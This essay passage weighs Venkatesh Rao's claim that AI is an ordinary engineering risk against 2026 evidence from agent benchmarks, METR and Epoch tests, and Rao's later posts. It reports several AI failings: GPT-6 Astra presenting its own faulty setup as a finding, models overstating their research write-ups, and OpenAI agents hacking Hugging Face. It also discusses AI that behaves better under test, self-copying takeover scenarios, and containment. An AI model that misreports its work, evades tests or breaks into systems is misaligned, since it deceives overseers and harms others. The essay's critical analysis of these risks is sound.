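ukc10014 asked about something more modest. GPT-3, with a careful prompt, could give sensible answers about a worker who had died. Could a successor find the family's address, choose a florist that delivers in the right country, and send flowers with a credit card that its owner had provided? It would need to know that people send flowers to the bereaved, and also where to stop. ukc10014 imagined it commissioning a mausoleum on the model of the one at Halicarnassus. ukc10014 took Rao to believe that practical obstacles would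 defeat a system with only a text-based picture of the world.

By 2026, it looks fairly ordinary for a model to do practical work on a computer. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model can take over chores such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and doing online research. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

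Another LessWrong reader objected that the internet is already connected to the physical world. It receives data from webcams, seismographs, weather stations and satellites, and it connects to robot arms, traffic lights and railway switches. A network with access to all of these could sense more of the planet than any animal. This is a good objection to the view that the internet is just old text, but GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of documents and had no such access. The connection starts to matter when a system can act through it, see the result and try something else, as AI agents now do.

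### What agents can do, and where they fail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI agents on its employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

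An earlier round in October illustrates such failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. When GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a badly cluttered chart. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually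 got it right the first time.

Agents have improved quickly at freelance work, from a low start. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a benchmark of paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and 3D design, in which human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5, which is older than the Fable 5.2 in Epoch's November test, did so on 15.8%.

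All these tests concern work on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, but by a definition that deliberately leaves out the physical world and dealing with other people. Someone who thinks bodies matter could fairly object that nobody has yet tested these systems on tasks that require a body. Still, Rao expected a text-trained system to be dreamlike and incoherent, whereas the agents in Epoch's tests resemble a quick, overconfident junior colleague who doesn't check for mistakes.

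### Rao on text and doubt

In February 2023, six months after his essay, Rao came close to describing this fault in *Text is All You Need* (Rao, 2023). He was reacting to "Sydney", the moody character that people had found in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He defines personhood narrowly, as the capacity to see others as persons and have them see you as one, and concludes that a big pile of text and some statistics are enough to produce it. In his view, a system doesn't need a body, a feel for physics or consciousness for this. He says this surprised him.

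Rao didn't change his mind about embodiment. He distinguishes being a person from "being" in a fuller sense, and he still calls embodiment "a necessary feature of the fullest kind of AI". If anything, this is firmer than his 2022 position, which treated a robot-like existence as one of several routes to worldlike experience. But he did change his opinion of text. He once treated it as a junk-heap and now calls it an "impressively rich map" of reality, though one with far less detail than reality itself. A map is about something, so this contradicts his earlier claim that internet data is not about anything, a conflict he doesn't mention.

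Rao thinks a text-only system can't doubt, because doubting requires awareness that words may not match the world, and the system has only the words. He found the expressions of doubt in chatbot transcripts unconvincing, like a color-blind person's clever descriptions of color. GPT-6 Astra's experiment is a good example, since a researcher who saw that 22% of runs had come back empty should have suspected the setup. But many human scientists have also mistaken a faulty instrument for a discovery, even though they had bodies. Developers can also train and test for doubt in the useful sense by planting a fault in an experiment and seeing whether the model looks for it.

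### Does their success fit Rao's exception?

Rao could defend his view better than his 2023 essay does by pointing out that today's agents didn't learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images and by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that a player has to work out by exploring. A system that acts, sees what changes and learns from the outcome has much in common with AlphaGo Zero, so its success may fall under Rao's exception and leave his rule about text intact.

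This defense would greatly weaken Rao's position. In 2022 he argued that a real alignment problem could arise only through structured training, and he nearly ruled out anyone taking that training far enough to produce one. If current agents owe their abilities to that kind of training, then companies have already started doing it and are spending heavily on it.

Comparing commercial models can't settle which explanation is right, because each model combines text, images and practice. A controlled experiment could settle it. Researchers would make three copies of one text-only model and, using the same computing power for each, train the first on more text, the second on images, and the third through trial and error in software. They would then test all three in unfamiliar settings and change something halfway through, as the taxi study did by closing streets. If Rao's rule is right, the text-only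 copy should fail badly however large it is, while at least one of the others copes. If text already supplies most of what an agent needs to know about the world, the text-only copy should cope too, perhaps more slowly and with more mistakes.

The experiment would also need a network that gets the same trial-and-error practice but no training on text. If that network never learns to order the flowers, practice alone can't explain what today's agents do.

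## Is AI an ordinary engineering risk?

Rao's third claim is that engineers and regulators can handle whatever danger AI poses with the kinds of methods they already have. He mostly asserts this in the essay and gives his reasons in the comments, where he answers Steven Byrnes's questions about an AI that had learned about the world through a body.

### Sharks, viruses and a ceiling

Rao leaned a little on the first of Byrnes's three options, that nobody will ever build such a machine. He thought even his own recipe for a worldlike AI was full of "massively unlikely developments", but he agreed that forever is a long time. He gave no argument for the second option, that the machine won't want to crush humanity. An AI with full experience, he wrote, would be a normal risk, and getting along with it would be like "aligning" with sharks or the COVID-19 virus. Sharks and viruses don't care what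 people want. People live with them because what they can do is limited, so, as another commenter pointed out, Rao's answer amounts mainly to the third option, that the machine won't be able to crush humanity.

Rao thinks a hundred times more computation won't make an agent a hundred times more effective, because the difficulty lies in dealing with reality. He adds that "there is a saturation function and we're already close to it", and suggests that this may be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter than us. In his view, people who fear AI assume that computing power alone can raise a machine's agency, its ability to get things done in the world, as far above ours as ours is above a virus's.

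The second claim is much stronger than the first, as a made-up formula shows. Suppose that agency rises with computation toward a maximum of 1:

$$A(c) = \frac{c}{c + k}$$

Here $c$ is computation, measured in human brains, and $k$ is the amount that gives half the maximum agency. If $k$ is 1/9, a person has an agency of 0.9, and a machine with 100 times the computation has 0.999, only 11% more. If $k$ is 99, a person has 0.01 and the machine has about 0.5, which is 50 times as much. Both curves flatten out, so 100 times the computation gives less than 100 times the agency in either case. Rao needs something like the first curve, but most of what he says fits the second equally well.

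The point about evolution only weakly supports the first curve. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and neither limits a data center. Humans are also a recent species, so evolution may not have got further yet.

One LessWrong reader complained that arguments like Rao's leave the limits of intelligence unclear. The reader asked whether a single program could play chess far better than any person, drive a million miles without an accident, prove the Riemann hypothesis and create a billion-dollar company. Rao could class chess and mathematics with Go, as closed worlds in which nothing unexpected comes in from outside, so creating the company would be a better test of his claim.

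### Faster progress on some tasks than others

AI progress seems to be speeding up, whereas one might expect it to slow if AI were close to a general ceiling. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR (November 2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*).

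Epoch AI tested a less tidy kind of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about their ability to invent one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

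These findings are compatible, because a well-specified task comes with a way to check the answer. Developers can train a model on thousands of such tasks and reward whatever passes, and a model can make many attempts and keep the best. In open-ended research, someone has to decide which question is worth asking, whether a surprising result is just a setup error, and when to give up on an idea. Those decisions are hard to score, so they are harder to train for and rarely appear in benchmarks.

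The steps that AI doesn't speed up can also delay the rest of the work. If AI makes 90% of a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole project goes about nine times faster. The project can never go more than ten times faster, no matter how fast the 90% becomes.

The evidence from 2026 supports Rao less than it might seem to. Models still do badly at some open-ended work, including much of the everyday work on which Epoch tested them. But results below human level can't show whether there is a ceiling just above it. METR's result does count against a general slowdown, though it leaves open whether models will make the same gains on tasks that nobody can specify.

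Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast it will get there. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, disputes the speed, arguing that a runaway cycle of AI improving itself is not imminent. Rao's ceiling is a claim about where AI is heading, so slow progress alone wouldn't prove him right.

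### Copies and second chances

The commenter who identified Rao's answer as the third option thought Rao had overlooked some advantages that require no extra cleverness. A machine can be fast and single-minded, and it can work with exact copies of itself. The commenter argued that an ordinary person can't take over the US government mainly because they would need many accomplices and the police would arrest them first, whereas a program can start more copies of itself. The commenter thought that even a copy of their own mind, given a company's cloud-computing account, could do catastrophic damage, with encrypting the hard disks of most of the world's computers as a lower bound.

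This argument doesn't depend on whether there is a ceiling, because a thousand people can do things that no individual can, however close each is to the limit. But identical programs have identical blind spots, so a defense that works against one may work against all of them, and every copy needs a computer that somebody else could switch off. Rao thought that the case for AI risk relied far too heavily on the phrase "instant self-replication", and that machines could not spread through the world like bacteria in a petri dish. The machines may not have to copy themselves, though. ukc10014 pointed out that companies and governments have their own reasons to run the same system in huge numbers, including profit and strategic advantage, which Rao's essay doesn't address.

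Rao replied that everything the commenter had described was a normal engineering risk, and that handling it would be a natural extension of learning to deal with reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The commenter answered that people survive a meltdown and can then build the next reactor differently or close the plants. Governments also recognize that reactors can melt down, but in 2022 they had no comparable rules for AI. A company that discovered a serious flaw in its training method might not have time to start again before a competitor went ahead.

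The most serious of these objections is that a failure might allow no second attempt. Engineers make things safe largely by studying failures and changing the design. Suppose, for illustration, that each major AI release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Over 50 releases, a society that could recover would expect one disaster or none, and would learn from any that happened. If the first disaster were final, society would have about a 61% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of getting through all 50 releases, and a disaster would leave nobody to learn from it.

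Rao's list of normal risks includes nuclear weapons, so he could reply that an irreversible danger can still be normal in his sense. But people have kept that danger in check with treaties, inspections and controls on particular materials, designed specifically for nuclear weapons. If that counts as normal risk management, a large program of work designed specifically for AI should count too, and then it is hard to see what Rao objects to in alignment research besides its vocabulary.

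Rao ended the exchange by saying that the two sides were too far apart for debate, which would be about as useful as one between creationists and evolutionists. He had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interests, and he was content to "let the verdict of history be the judge." The commenter replied that if the worried side were right, no one would be left to hear the verdict.

### Bridges, thermostats and trading algorithms

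ukc10014 went through Rao's examples of normal risks and found that they had little in common. Bridges are an old technology and usually fail one at a time. Car steering and simple thermostats are feedback devices that manufacturers understand well and can recall. A faulty software update could disable Teslas in many countries at once, which is closer to the worry about AI, but the maker would know what it had sent out. Nuclear weapons and drones are terrible because people aim them at other people. In most of these cases the danger is well understood and stays in one place, and none of them involves software that tries to deceive its users.

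Deception matters because engineers rely heavily on tests to judge whether a system is safe. A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, but a system that could recognize a test and behave better during it would make those tests unreliable.

Trading algorithms were the example ukc10014 thought closest to AI. Even a bank's senior managers may not understand how its trading systems reach their decisions. The systems are spread around the world and connected by contracts, so a failure in one place can cause losses somewhere unexpected, immediately or much later. Traders also have strong incentives to maximize whatever determines their bonuses and to work around the rules. ukc10014 expected the same of widely deployed AI, and took the long aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis as a sign of how badly such systems can fail. The crisis can also support Rao, since governments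 stepped in to contain it and markets recovered, though only after enormous damage.

### More flaws than fixes

Software security shows how AI can strain an ordinary engineering method. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the program, they write a correction, and users install it. This method is decades old and doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. AI has made finding flaws much faster. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The reviewers, from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. About 4% of the total had been fixed.

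Some of the 4,866 may be recent reports or minor bugs, and a reported flaw is safer than one that only an attacker knows about. The maintainers may also catch up, especially if AI gets better at writing fixes. Still, the figures show a gap in Rao's argument. He calls a risk normal if established methods can handle it, but the right method can still be far too slow. Whether a method can keep up depends on how quickly problems arrive, which Rao never discusses.

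### Normal technology without the philosophy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a better answer to the question of speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own delays. For example, a hospital can't safely use a new diagnostic system until it has tested the system and reorganized its work, even if the underlying model improves every month.

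They also focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. A very capable system has little power unless people grant it or fail to stop the system from taking it, so they look for safety in access controls, monitoring and institutions that can absorb failures. They propose something like Rao's ceiling, but more modest. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance and human resistance limit what anyone can achieve. Researchers can test these predictions because they concern specific tasks.

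None of this depends on what it is like to be a machine, so Rao's conclusion can hold even if his philosophical argument fails, but it then needs different support. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their view if AI were adopted quickly, or if companies gave AI systems a lot of power with little supervision.

Narayanan holds the "normal" view of AI, but he thinks regulators should target fully closed-loop self-improvement in particular. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Commenting on a chart in the same post, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He noted that companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need people, and that it remains unclear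 how much their users have gained. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, and he welcomes this because it keeps them in control. But he thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement could end that arrangement.

### Rao's views in 2026

Rao returned to the subject in at least five posts between late August and late October 2026. On August 31 he published *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, named after James Thurber's fictional daydreamer, who imagines himself in heroic adventures. The post is about the stories people told about an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

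The most popular of these stories was by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described three AI "civilizations" that rose and fell in turn (Wright, 2026, *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*). The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought this language was misleading, but he accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that developers needed much better testing and containment (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). This illustrates what Rao's critics had told him in 2022, because the break-in still has to be explained even without the talk of civilizations, which Rao would want removed.

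Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that recent testing failures at leading AI companies came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them, and that security standards already several years old would have prevented the failures. That supports Rao's view of the remedy. It is less encouraging about whether companies will apply it, since these are among the best-informed in the world about AI and did not follow the standards available to them.

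In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) still calls "super" and "general" vague, ill-posed adjectives, and compares them to the epicycles that astronomers added to save the theory that everything circles the earth. He thinks people rush to ask whether AI will be good or bad before they understand what it is. But he now describes the internet, which he called a "junk-heap" in 2022, as a worldwide accumulation of human culture and the environment in which AI developed.

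The post also makes a much bigger claim about the future. About two billion years ago, one simple cell took in another, and the two became permanently dependent on each other. The cell taken in evolved into mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. Rao suggests that human culture may be going through a similar reorganization, with people as the mitochondria and AI as the nucleus. He says this is not obviously good or bad, and he suspects that some future in which people are no longer at the center is unavoidable. The comparison is not very comforting, because mitochondria lost most of their genes, many of them to the nucleus, and can no longer live on their own. Such a change would be hard to call an ordinary engineering risk, even if it happened gradually and harmed nobody.

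A day later, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argued that people who want rapid progress should support "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing means deliberately choosing how fast AI development goes, but adds that nobody has worked out what this would involve in practice. Rao's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about haste. His argument is consistent with his earlier view, since engineers often slow down a project to avoid accidents, but on this practical question he agrees with some of the people whose fears he had dismissed.

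His attitude to those people hardened that same week. In 2022 he had told them that bridging the divide was not particularly important and that each side should go its own way. In *EA Safety*, Rao calls them part of an "EA formation" that includes philanthropists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry, and he wants other institutions to check its growing power. He accepts that its aims are generally good. His main criticism is that its members are comfortable changing an estimate from 80% to 60% but seldom doubt the framework behind it. This is a reasonable warning about putting precise numbers on poorly understood risks. It also applies to Rao, because someone unsure which framework is right has little basis for rating a real alignment problem as no more likely than the discovery of ghosts.

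By October, Rao was explaining the fear of AI through economic history. Mercantilists, who dominated European economic thinking before capitalism, treated wealth as a fixed stock that one country could gain only at another's expense. In *Cognitive Mercantilism*, Rao (2026) argues that people who panic about AI think of intelligence the same way. They expect elites to hoard it and machines to leave billions of people with nothing useful to do. Perhaps 80% of people once worked on the land. Better farming made most of that labor unnecessary, and their descendants found other work and ate better. Rao expects people will similarly be able to enjoy much more intelligence than they produce.

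This is a hopeful answer to the fear of becoming useless, but it doesn't address the fear of losing control, because farmers never had to stop grain from interfering with the farm. Three weeks earlier, without mentioning Rao, Tooze (2026) warned in *Against historic normalization* that people who turn to history for guidance about the present tend to choose stories with reassuring endings.

The post also uses "intelligence" in a way that conflicts with Rao's 2022 essay. He treats it as something people can produce and consume in varying amounts, and he describes market capitalism as the first "planetary intelligence". Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a market, so if a market can be intelligent, a machine that experiences nothing can be too.
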